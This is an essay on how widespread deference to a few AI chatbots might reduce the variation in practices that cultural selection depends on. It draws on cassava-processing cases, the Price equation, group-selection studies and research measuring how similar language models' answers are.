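# Loss of variation when many people defer to the same few AI models

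## Competing practices, copying, and advice from a few models

Cultural evolution is change in what people do and believe through variation, copying, and the uneven spread of variants. The unit that changes is a practice, which is a way of doing something that other people can copy, such as a farming method, a feeding rule for infants or a norm. Variation means differences in practice between people in one group or between whole groups. Selection is the spread of some practices over others because of their results. Social learning, which is learning from what others do or say instead of by one's own trials, connects variation and selection. With all three, practices can improve over generations even if nobody understands why they work.

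Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, very many people have begun asking large language models for practical advice, as they do parents, neighbours and doctors. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. A handful of them give most of the answers, which could slow cultural evolution. If everyone takes the same advice, people try fewer versions of a practice and have fewer results to compare. If that advice is wrong, nobody is doing anything different that could reveal the mistake by working better.

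Deference means following advice because of its source, without checking the reasons for it. It can be reasonable, because nobody has time to check everything. People deferred to their elders long before they could defer to software. Whether deference does harm depends on where the advice came from and how many others follow the same source.

### Bitter manioc

The standard example of a practice that works without anyone knowing why comes from Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces much of his chapter on it. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root and the staple food of several hundred million people. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release hydrogen cyanide when eaten. These varieties also grow well in poor soil, partly because the poison keeps insects off, so people have good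 reason to plant them.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, which separates the liquid from the fibre and the starch. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking and eating them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

Most of those steps look unnecessary to a cook who wants to save time. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea that come soon after a bad meal. But *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a food-safety assessment, reports that boiling fresh roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide, probably because heat disables the enzymes that would otherwise break the compounds down. The slow damage (goitre, nerve disease, paralysis of the legs) appears only after years of eating food that tastes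 fine. A woman who dropped the extra steps would see no harm at first, and when her family fell ill long afterwards, the cause would not be obvious.

Henrich calls a practice like this causally opaque, meaning that the people who carry it out cannot easily infer what each step is for. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* reports that, when asked, they answer "this is our culture". His explanation is that people copied the healthier and more successful members of their communities over generations, and the safer procedure spread along with their other practices.

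That explanation requires that households at some point prepared manioc in different ways. If every household had always only boiled it, all would have had about the same amount of goitre, and there would have been no healthier neighbour to copy. We have to infer this variation in the Amazon, because nobody wrote down how the procedure came about.

In one African case, though, researchers found the rival versions side by side. *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling, compared two regions of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1989. In villages in Bandundu, people suffered from konzo, a disease that abruptly and permanently paralyses both legs, while nobody had reported an outbreak in Bas-Zaire. People in both regions soak cassava roots in water before drying or cooking them. All 20 women interviewed in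 Bas-Zaire soaked them for at least four nights, which discussion groups there called the absolute minimum. Women in Bandundu had once soaked them for four or five nights too. Then in 1975 a new highway to the capital brought traders with lorries, who asked for roots soaked only two or three nights because well-soaked pieces broke up on the road. When prices were good, women cut the soaking to one or two nights, and in the dry season their families often ate those roots as well.

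The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Bas-Zaire was less poor, and its main dish needs soft roots, so cooks there could hardly skip the soaking. Still, the link between skipping the soaking and paralysis would have been much harder to see without a region that kept the old method.

Banea and his co-authors also had two local women prepare flour by three different shortcuts, then measured the poison in milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of dry flour. The level considered safe was 10.

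| Shortcut | Poison left in the flour |
|---|---|
| Soaked one night, dried whole | 115 |
| Soaked one night, pounded small, dried briefly | 26 |
| Soaked two nights, pounded small, dried briefly | 185 |

The longest soaking gave the worst flour. The poison breaks down only while the pulp is moist. Roots soaked for two nights were soft enough for the women to squeeze out most of the water, so the small pieces dried before all the poison had broken down. No cook could have worked this out by reasoning. The researchers' advice for Bandundu was "Stick to grandmother's methods".

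Mercier and Morin dispute Henrich's reading in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* They point out that the laborious Tukanoan steps have noticeable benefits, removing the bitterness and preventing immediate sickness, so only the resting period is a real puzzle. They wrote to Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who had done most of the field research, and she replied that resting gives the bread a sourer taste and a better texture, and that people often remarked on how well a woman made it. The Tukanoans therefore had a reason to wait two days that didn't depend on blind faith. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it, in which case conformity would still be part of the explanation. They propose settling this with a tasting test on people from other cultures.

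The African case gives them some support. The women of Bandundu knew that short-soaked roots could make a family dizzy and sick within hours, and took the risk because they needed the money. Tukanoan growers also have reasons for preferring toxic plants. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (Wilson and Dufour, 2017) traces the preference to higher yields and to the food that a woman means to make from the plants. Users of a practice probably know part of why it works, but seldom all of it. The same seems true of bow-makers among the Hadza, who live by foraging. *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* compared the makers' beliefs about bow design with engineering research, and *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary in *Current Biology*, took the results to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

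The dispute over why people copy matters less for AI advice than it might seem to. Selection acts on ways of preparing manioc whether people copy them out of faith or because the bread is good, as long as the methods differ and the better ones spread. It matters more which results people can see, because selection favours whatever people notice and copy, which may not be what is good for them. In Bandundu, people could see the cash on the day of the sale but not the paralysis, so short soaking spread even though it crippled people.

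Some researchers also doubt that selection is the main influence on how practices develop. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes cultural attraction theory, which holds that people rebuild what they learn as they learn it and tend to rebuild it in similar ways. On this view, practices come to resemble each other more through this shared reshaping than through competition between versions. For practices that the theory describes correctly, a loss of variation would do less harm, because selection wasn't improving them much to begin with.

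### One adviser for very many people

A girl learns to prepare manioc from the women around her, and girls in the next village learn from other women. If one woman teaches it badly, the mistake stays local for a while, and people nearby can see both how she prepares it and how her family fares.

The same AI model answers people everywhere at once, and a change to it can alter the advice for all its users on the same day. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on how these models affect language and thinking. They note that millions of people receive the same completions, often from a few dominant commercial platforms. Even a small, isolated group normally develops its own differences from its members' experience. They worry that a system used worldwide may prevent those differences from arising.

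Chatbot advice is also private. Books and broadcasts reach millions too, but anyone can quote them and argue with them in public. A conversation with a model takes place on one person's phone, so her neighbour may see what she plants or how she feeds her child without learning where the idea came from. Ten people who all consulted the same model can then seem to have reached the same judgement independently.

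People who consult the same model can still get different answers, because answers change with the wording of the question and providers increasingly tailor them to the individual user. Sharing a model makes people more likely to get the same advice, but how much more likely has to be measured.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, and lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of individual accounts. In the company's earlier study of more than a million chats from mid-2024 to mid-2025, practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, was the largest category at 28.3%, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. By June 2025, nearly three-quarters of conversations had nothing to do with work. Tutoring made up about a tenth of all messages, according to the United Nations University's *What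 over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Health accounts for more than 5%, and OpenAI estimates that some 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about it, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026).

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026 by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. Around four in ten used them to look for information. One in five used them for medical advice and one in five for diet and fitness, according to ABC News's coverage of the survey. One in ten used them for emotional support. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so machine-written answers also reach people who never open a chatbot.

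A few companies make the chatbots that most people use. In the same survey, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Google's Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI came next, and about one adult in ten or fewer used each of Grok, Claude and Character.ai. About half of adults use any chatbot, so roughly nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT. These figures count people rather than questions, many people use more than one product, and the shares may differ in other countries.

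The figures on how many of these people defer are much less striking. In October 2025 only 7% of American adults got health information from chatbots often or extremely often and 59% never did, which put chatbots last among seven sources, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reported a West Health and Gallup survey from late 2025 in which one adult in four used AI for health information, and more than half of the respondents used it before or after seeing a doctor. Those people also get a doctor's opinion. But 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not, and for some of them the chatbot may be the only adviser.

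In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), nearly all of those who use chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful. But people can find advice helpful even when it is incomplete. Someone who only boils bitter manioc would also call the recipe helpful, although boiling alone can leave harmful amounts of cyanide.

### Machine culture

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argued in *Machine culture* that intelligent machines change all three parts of cultural evolution, which they list as variation, transmission (the passing on of practices through social learning) and selection. Machines add variation when they recombine existing ideas or find new ones. Language models transmit what people have written. Recommendation systems select by determining which people and products a user sees, and users also select when they choose one machine over another.

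One well-documented case is evidence against the worry that people's choices will vary less if they all learn from the same AI. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and everybody studied its play. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely risen since 1950, then rose sharply after the match. Some of the gain came from players who copied AlphaGo's moves, but players also began to make moves that resembled neither earlier human play nor the program's.

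It isn't clear how far this carries over to chatbots. A game of Go ends within hours with a known winner, so players can quickly discover that a machine's idea is bad, whereas the effects of a feeding rule for infants may take years to appear. AlphaGo also discovered moves by playing against itself, while language models, as Brinkmann and his co-authors note, mainly learn to reproduce what people have already produced. But a language model is trained on a much wider range of text than any person has read, so it can add variation to a community by introducing a method from elsewhere that the community had never heard of.

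Brinkmann and colleagues name two opposite dangers. Market power and regulation might leave the world with "a small number of monolithic models" and less cultural diversity. Or models might adapt so closely to each user's outlook that people lose a shared picture of the world. They do not say which is more likely, and they were writing when the number of different models was growing fast. They call their list of possible effects tentative conjectures and leave open the question of how much diversity would be healthy.

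### The argument in seven steps

The first of those two dangers can be set out as a chain of claims. Each can fail while the others hold.

1. Many people defer to models. They follow the advice because a model gave it. This fails if most users treat the answer as one opinion among several, as people who also see a doctor may well do.
2. Each model gives a narrow range of answers. A thousand people with the same problem get only a few different recommendations. This fails if the details that users supply, or the provider's personalisation, lead to advice that differs in substance.
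3. Different models err alike. This fails if their mistakes scatter, so that the users of one product avoid what the users of another are doing wrong. The more one provider dominates, the less this step matters.
4. Users act on the answers. They may instead forget them, adapt them or find them too expensive. The women of Bandundu knew the safer method and didn't always follow it.
5. Practices converge. This fails if people apply the same advice to different soils and kitchens and end up doing different things. It also fails if they were already alike, because they all followed the same textbook or official guideline before.
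6. Selection slows. With fewer versions in use there are smaller differences in results for anyone to copy, a relation that has an exact mathematical form. This fails if the variety that remains is enough, or if researchers compare methods deliberately and no longer depend on chance differences between households.
7. Shared errors escape notice. This fails if the harm is plain without any comparison, as with food that makes people vomit the same evening, or if enough people outside the system still do things another way. About half of American adults don't use chatbots at all.

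Suppose the women of both Congolese regions had asked the same model how long to soak their roots, and all had received the answer "two nights". Konzo could then have appeared in both regions, leaving the investigators no healthy region for comparison. They might still have found the cause by measuring the poison in the flour, but only if they already suspected the flour. Now suppose the answer had been four nights. Every village that followed this advice would have been safer at once, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Uniform advice has no immediate drawback if it is right and no better practice remains to be found. The argument against it concerns cases where it is wrong, or where a better practice exists that nobody has tried yet.

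An argument that depends on seven claims is also weaker than it sounds when each claim seems plausible. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21%. The claims are not independent, since someone who defers to a model is also more likely to act on its recommendations, so this figure only illustrates why the whole argument should not be judged by its most convincing claim. Most of the claims are also matters of degree. For example, the ways people write job applications may become much more alike while the ways they farm hardly converge at all.

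## Why selection stops when everyone does the same thing

The claim that selection slows as practices converge comes from the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Biologists apply it to genes, but it works for anything people copy, because it only tracks who passed what on to whom. It divides the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes during copying.

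Imagine a district where every farmer plants maize by some method. Call z the harvest, in sacks per field, that a farmer's method gives in an average year. Call w the number of farmers who use her method the following year because they learned it from her, counting the farmer herself if she keeps it. Learners seldom copy exactly, so call d the average difference between the harvest from their version and the harvest from hers. If Z is the average of z over all farmers and W is the average of w, then from one year to the next the average harvest changes by

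ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here E stands for an average and Cov for covariance, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Cov(w, z) is the average, across all farmers, of each farmer's difference from the average w multiplied by her difference from the average z. The selection term, Cov(w, z) / W, is positive when farmers with better methods attract more imitators. The transmission term, E(w × d) / W, covers changes between teacher and learner, including mistakes, adjustments to local soil and deliberate improvements.

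If every farmer uses the same method, each farmer's z equals Z, so every one of those multiplications contains a zero and the selection term is zero. Some farmers will still harvest more than others because they have better soil or more rain, and their neighbours may copy them eagerly. But the neighbours already use the same method, so copying doesn't change the average.

The equation is true by definition, which limits what anyone can prove with it. Variation doesn't guarantee improvement, as the spread of short soaking in Bandundu showed. When the selection term is zero, improvement that needs no understanding stops, but an agronomist can still work out a better version of the only method in use. That gain appears in the transmission term.

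### Three methods against one piece of advice

Suppose the district has three methods, which yield 8, 10 and 12 sacks, and a third of the farmers use each. Farmers copy each method in proportion to its yield, so a farmer who harvests 12 sacks attracts one and a half times as many imitators as one who harvests 8. They copy exactly, and nobody invents anything, so the transmission term is zero. When copying is proportional to yield, the selection term is the variance of the harvests divided by their average. At the start that is 2.67 divided by 10, a gain of 0.27 sacks.

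In a second district, all farmers take the same advice from one AI model at the start of the first round, and the advice is worth 10.5 sacks.

| Round | Farmers using the methods worth 8, 10 and 12 | Average harvest with copying | Average harvest with uniform advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 27%, 33%, 40% | 10.27 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 21%, 32%, 47% | 10.52 | 10.50 |
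| 3 | 16%, 31%, 53% | 10.75 | 10.50 |
| 10 | 1%, 14%, 85% | 11.67 | 10.50 |

The advised farmers gain more at first, but the copying farmers overtake them in the second round and have harvested slightly more in total by the third. The copying farmers' average keeps rising towards 12, while the advised farmers' average stays at 10.5 as long as the advice stays the same.

This result depends heavily on how good the advice is. Advice worth 11.5 would stay ahead of copying until the eighth round. Eight rounds take eight years if each is a growing season, or about two centuries if each is a generation, as may be the case for rules about raising children. Copying never overtakes advice worth 12 or more, because the district has no better method to copy.

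It also matters whether anyone revises the advice based on results. Copying in this example never adds more than 0.27 sacks in a round, so a provider that started at 10.5 sacks and improved its advice by 0.3 every round would stay ahead. But it would be hard to know what to change, because if every farmer follows the advice, their harvests show how well it works but not whether another method would work better. To find out, the provider would need trials, a sound theory of maize, or some farmers who ignore the advice.

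Conditions can also change. Suppose that after the third round a new pest reverses the ranking of the methods, so that the one that yielded 12 sacks now yields 8 and the one that yielded 8 now yields 12. The copying district's average falls to 9.25 sacks. But 16% of its farmers still use the method that is now best, others begin to copy them, and three rounds later the average is back at 10 and rising. In a district where everyone had followed advice to use the 12-sack method, the average would fall to 8 and stay there until the advice changed.

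Selection reduces variation even when no AI model is involved. By the tenth round, only about 1% of the copying farmers still use the method that was once worst. If the pest arrived then, their harvest would fall to 8.33 sacks and take ten rounds to get back to 10. People who copy success eventually become alike, and the district stays adaptable only if mistakes, experiments and newcomers keep adding methods. A community that defers to AI models should therefore be compared with one that is also losing variety, but more slowly.

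Universal deference is an extreme case as well. If 90% of the farmers took the advice worth 10.5 and the other 10% were divided equally among the old methods, the method worth 12 would start with about 3% of farmers. It could still displace the others, but it would take 25 rounds to reach half the district, compared with three without the advice. This assumes that the advised farmers copy a neighbour who does better. If they follow the model regardless of their neighbours' results, they never adopt the better method. Researchers have also simulated groups with an AI adviser, which allows for more realistic behaviour than this arithmetic.

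### What neighbours can compare and what only communities can

The example treats the district as one pool in which any farmer can copy any other. Real people are divided into villages, peoples and countries, so it matters whether they differ within these groups or between them. If everyone in an upper village uses the method worth 8 and everyone in a lower village uses the method worth 12, all the variation lies between the villages, and nobody learns anything by watching their neighbors. If families moved until half the farmers in each village used each method, the total variation would be the same, but all of it would lie within the villages.

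For a planting method, the move is an improvement, because a farmer can try a new tool or seed on her own field, keep most of the benefit, and compare her harvest with that of a neighbour who has similar soil. An AI model could have the same effect without anybody moving, by describing the lower village's methods to the upper village. The villages would become more alike, but families in the upper village would differ more from one another for a time, so this should not be counted as a loss of useful variation.

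To learn how a marriage norm affects a society, somebody has to compare whole communities. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana. Among them, a wife takes on her husband's social identity only if the couple married by local custom, which includes paying bride price. Otherwise she keeps her father's. A single couple who skipped the payment would find out what happens to people who break the rule, but not what life is like in a society without bride price, because everyone around them would still follow the custom.

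Handley and Mathew explain the problem with two imaginary rules about stealing livestock. One population forbids theft from anyone who keeps the same rule, and another forbids theft only from relatives. The population with the wider rule should do better over time, since its members lose fewer animals to each other. Yet a person in the other population who adopted the wider rule alone would break the local norm and be worse off. She can adopt it only if she moves away or most of her neighbours switch at the same time.

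The Price equation can take account of this if p is the share of people who follow a norm and their average success is set at 1:

Δp = βg × Vg + βw × Vw

Vg is the variance between groups and Vw is the variance within them. The number βg measures how much better groups do when more of their members follow the norm, and βw measures how much better or worse a follower does than other members of the same group. A norm that helps the group but harms the individual who follows it has a positive βg and a negative βw. It spreads only if the benefit to the group divided by the harm to the individual is larger than Vw / Vg.

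Researchers usually report the share of all variation that lies between groups, Vg / (Vg + Vw), which they call F_ST. *Why cultural distance can promote* explains that a value near 0 means people within any one group differ about as much as people in the whole population. A value near 1 means almost all the variation lies between groups. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, calculated F_ST for pairs of neighbouring countries from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. They chose neighbours because groups have to be in contact before they can compete. The average was 0.08, so about 8% of the variation lay between the two countries in a pair. This is roughly ten times the genetic figure, which is why they think selection between large groups is more plausible for culture than for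 genes.

Handley and Mathew did the same for 49 norms, using answers from 759 Kenyan herders. The right-hand column below follows from the condition for the spread of a norm that disadvantages the people who follow it.

| Groups compared | Share of variation between groups | Least ratio of group benefit to individual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clans and territorial sections (Handley and Mathew) | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
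| Neighbouring countries, average (Bell and colleagues) | 0.08 | 11.5 |
| Kenyan ethnic groups (Handley and Mathew) | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |

A modest loss of difference between groups can therefore make selection between them much less effective. If advice from the same few models reduced the difference between two peoples from 0.2 to 0.05, the ratio required for a norm that disadvantages the individuals who keep it would rise from 4 to 19. But Boyd and Richerson (2010) point out in *Transmission coupling mechanisms* that many norms are stable once most people keep them, because anyone who deviates loses by it. Competition between groups that have settled on different stable norms doesn't have to work against selection inside each group. The ratios in the table matter much less for these norms, but selection between groups still requires groups with different norms.

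F_ST can also fail to show the loss of variation that a shared adviser might cause. It is a ratio, so if advice halved the variance both between and within groups, F_ST would stay the same, although selection would have only half as much variation to act on. A study of convergence should report both variances as well as the ratio. When everybody does the same thing, there is no variation to divide between and within groups. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework*, a study of 44 management practices in three Californian wine regions, notes that in this case "there is nothing to select".

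### How slowly groups replace each other

In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' records of clans in New Guinea, where people fought often, to estimate how fast this kind of selection works at its harshest. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans disappeared in each generation of 25 years. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that the rates across peoples ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. A clan typically disappeared when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

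Soltis and his co-authors estimated that at such rates a practice that benefits the group would take 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations, to spread to most groups in a population. That estimate is for a place where a clan had about a one in six chance of disappearing each generation.

Even this may be optimistic for the norms that matter here. Peter Turchin, who studies the rise of large societies, notes that the clans that destroyed one another mostly belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. They had much the same customs, so the fighting, though intense, did little to select one culture over another. Whole cultures seldom died out, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. The clan figures from Kenya are consistent with this, since clans of the same people differ far less than different peoples do.

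Groups can also learn from each other without any of them being destroyed. People copy the institutions of a richer neighbour, or move there and adopt its ways. Both can happen within a lifetime, but they require societies to be visibly different. If chatbots spread a mistaken rule of conduct to most countries within a few years, waiting for the societies that adopted it to fail and be replaced would take centuries. Imitation could correct the mistake much faster, provided some society had kept a better rule and outsiders could tell that the rule was why it did well.

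### Hanson's claim that the variety had already gone

Robin Hanson, an economist, believes that modern societies damaged this selection process long before chatbots existed. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he limits the claim to norms, status markers and other features that people who live together can't easily vary one by one. He thinks songs and technology are doing well. He compares the difference to biology, where some features vary among members of a species, while others define the species and improve only when some species outlast others.

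His reasons appear at length in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with him. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Peace, wealth and medicine mean that cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms help a society last, and the economy has been doubling faster than every twenty years, so norms go out of date quickly. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and sees falling birth rates as its clearest symptom. He expects population to shrink, innovation to stop within about a century, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to inherit the world over several hundred years. (He also thinks that AIs might form new cultures of their own.)

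If Hanson is right, AI models would be adding to an old problem, because much of the variety in norms that they might destroy is already gone. The available measurements don't settle whether this has happened. Survey figures from Bell and his co-authors show that neighbouring modern nations still differ. Handley and Mathew also cite comparisons of the United States and China with other countries in which 10% to 20% of the variation lay between countries, about as much as they found between Kenyan ethnic groups. These results suggest that the world doesn't have a single culture. But Hanson is mainly talking about elites, whom national surveys hardly capture, and nobody ran such surveys among the peasant cultures of 1700, so the size of any decline is unknown. The figures also depend on which groups one compares. When they are ethnic groups within the same country, only about 1% to 2% of the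 variation in survey answers lies between them.

The evidence from New Guinea also casts doubt on the other half of Hanson's claim, the loss of selection pressure. If whole cultures seldom died out there, selection between cultures was already weak in at least some of the small, warring societies that are supposed to show it at work. Hanson could answer that slow selection was good enough while conditions changed slowly, because what matters is the speed of selection relative to the speed of change. That seems logically right to me, but it makes rapid change the main problem, and returning to many small cultures would not slow the change down. Hanson also gives little weight to imitation and migration. People can abandon a norm without their society dying out, so the survival of nearly all modern societies is poor evidence that selection has stopped.

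A different objection is that if the Amish replaced the modern world, selection would be working as it should. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view the drift is a problem, since evolution is still working when a better adapted culture replaces a poorly adapted one. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would be lost with it, much as Romans who liked theirs had reason to prevent its fall. That is a good reason to worry, but it is separate from the worry about selection. A practice can spread well but be bad for the people who live by it, or be good for them but spread poorly, so anyone who wants more selection on norms has to say what the norms should be selected for.

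Hanson's forecast about innovation is the part most open to dispute. It relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Robert Boyd doubts that science and engineering depend so heavily on population size, because universities and laboratories now do deliberately what villages once did by accident. He would worry about a population of 100,000, but not about one in the billions. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the economic research. The narrower claim about norms could be true even if Boyd is right, because laboratories don't test marriage norms as they test seeds.

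### Whether selection between groups explains much at all

Both Hanson's argument and the worry about norms depend on the idea that competition between groups shaped human customs, which many researchers doubt. Some think that help for relatives and the exchange of favours explain most human cooperation. Others think that people are kind to strangers because their minds evolved in small bands where hardly anyone was a stranger. The psychologist Steven Pinker sees no need to add another level of selection to evolutionary theory. Henrich replied that biologists study sexual selection separately, although it is part of natural selection, because breaking a complicated process into parts helps them understand it. His reply supports group selection as a way to analyse evolution, but how much selection between groups has shaped human customs is an empirical question.

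Handley and Mathew acknowledge that the evidence had been mostly indirect. They tested the prediction that, if competition between cultural groups shaped the norms of cooperation, people should be readier to help members of culturally similar groups. They gave the herders 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and varied the stranger's group. As the cultural difference between two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a herder would approve of the cooperative act fell by nearly half. Geographic distance had no significant effect of its own.

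The result fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Cultural difference and distance had a correlation of 0.93 in this sample, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that norms about cattle raiding, which followed distance least closely, predicted cooperation best. The herders were also judging stories, and they may act differently when real cattle are involved. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they are culturally closer to that clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they need the Samburu as allies. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have discussed the matter and agreed on a sensible policy.

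If most norms came from argument and bargaining among people who could see their own interests, losing the differences between societies would do less damage than Hanson fears. It would still do some, because people arguing about a rule often point to a place that does without it. The argument about maize, cassava and infant feeding doesn't depend on this dispute, because the comparison there is between households, and it fails only if the households have come to do the same thing.

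## How similar the models' answers and errors are

Chatbots can make households' practices more similar only if they give households similar advice. One model may give thousands of people the same answer, and models from different companies may also give the same answers, or at least make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured both, mostly with essays, quiz questions and forecasts, because these are easier to collect and score than advice on sowing maize or feeding an infant. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about household practices.

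### The range of answers from one model

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one. It learns these probabilities in pre-training from text that people wrote, so it is more likely to repeat common claims than rare ones. At that stage the model still reproduces much of the variety in the text. If a third of farming manuals recommend early sowing, about a third of the model's answers about when to sow should too.

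The company then tunes the model, often by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Suppose six in ten raters prefer an answer that recommends late sowing. A model tuned only to win such comparisons would recommend late sowing every time, because raters are more likely to choose that answer. Companies limit how far tuning can change a model, so the real narrowing is milder.

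In *Narrowing the Horizon*, a review of research on narrow answers, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) report that studies most consistently identify tuning as the main cause. For example, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wu and co-authors that the programs a model writes vary less than the programs it learned from, and that those written by models tuned on human ratings vary even less. But Peter and colleagues point out that narrowing can also be an improvement, since tuning should make answers less toxic and more accurate. For example, a model that stopped recommending two nights' soaking for bitter manioc would give less varied but better advice.

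*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, measured how wide the range of models' answers is. The researchers tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's models up to GPT-5), but not Claude or Gemini. They asked each model about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, free speech and K-pop, in 200 different wordings. They then used another model to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million single claims, and grouped the claims that mean the same thing.

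To turn the groups into a score, they borrowed a measure from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is one group's share of all claims, and the sum runs over all groups. A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. A model that makes one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% each scores about 1.8, because readers rarely see the other three. Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so Wright and his co-authors also trimmed the models' samples until all were about equally complete.

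GPT-5 had the widest range of any model, with an average score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, so search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison without changing the percentage, and so describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied. Wright and colleagues regard the gap as a minimum, because the 40 results were a much less complete sample of what a search could find than the models' answers were of what the models could produce.

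Most models scored far lower than GPT-5. A typical model scored about 940 when it answered from memory and about 660 higher when it could look up web pages first. Larger models tended to have a narrower range than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text. Newer models had a wider range than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. That trend counts against the idea that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn from them.

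The comparison with Google is hard to relate to what people see, because it sets all the claims a model makes across 200 wordings against all the claims on 40 web pages, and hardly anybody reads 40 pages. If most searchers click on one of the first few results, they too end up with much the same claims. The score also counts false claims the same as true ones, so a few inaccurate pages would raise it. Wright and his co-authors acknowledge that diversity has to be considered together with accuracy and relevance. The 200 wordings changed the form of the request but not the circumstances of the person asking, so the study didn't test whether a farmer who mentions sandy soil gets different advice from one who mentions clay.

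The findings of Wright and his co-authors on local knowledge seem more relevant to practices. For eight countries, they checked the models' claims about public figures and historical events against Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English pages significantly more in five countries and the local pages significantly more in none. Search results helped the models more with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with others, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States. If the same holds for farming or child care, models will tend to leave out methods that people have described only in their own language or never written down, which make up much of the variation between groups.

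### Whether different models have the same ideas

Each model's narrow range of answers would matter less if different models gave different answers. Families in a village would still use several methods if some used ChatGPT and others used Gemini.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, collecting 50 answers per model to each request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these to score similarity, with texts that mean the same thing scoring close to 1. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked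 for a metaphor about time, 25 models from many companies mostly answered that time is a river.

It isn't clear whether 0.8 is a high score. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they share no subject, and Jiang and her co-authors present that figure only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues proposed a more demanding comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. Answers to one request share vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ, which could explain much of the similarity in the first study, but not all of it, because the pairs in that study passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

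They also repeated the test with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% still used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute this concentration, but they object to describing the answers as two clusters, river and weaver, when the rest is a long tail of 36 other comparisons. They also show that time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so the results for time overstate how repetitive the models are in general.

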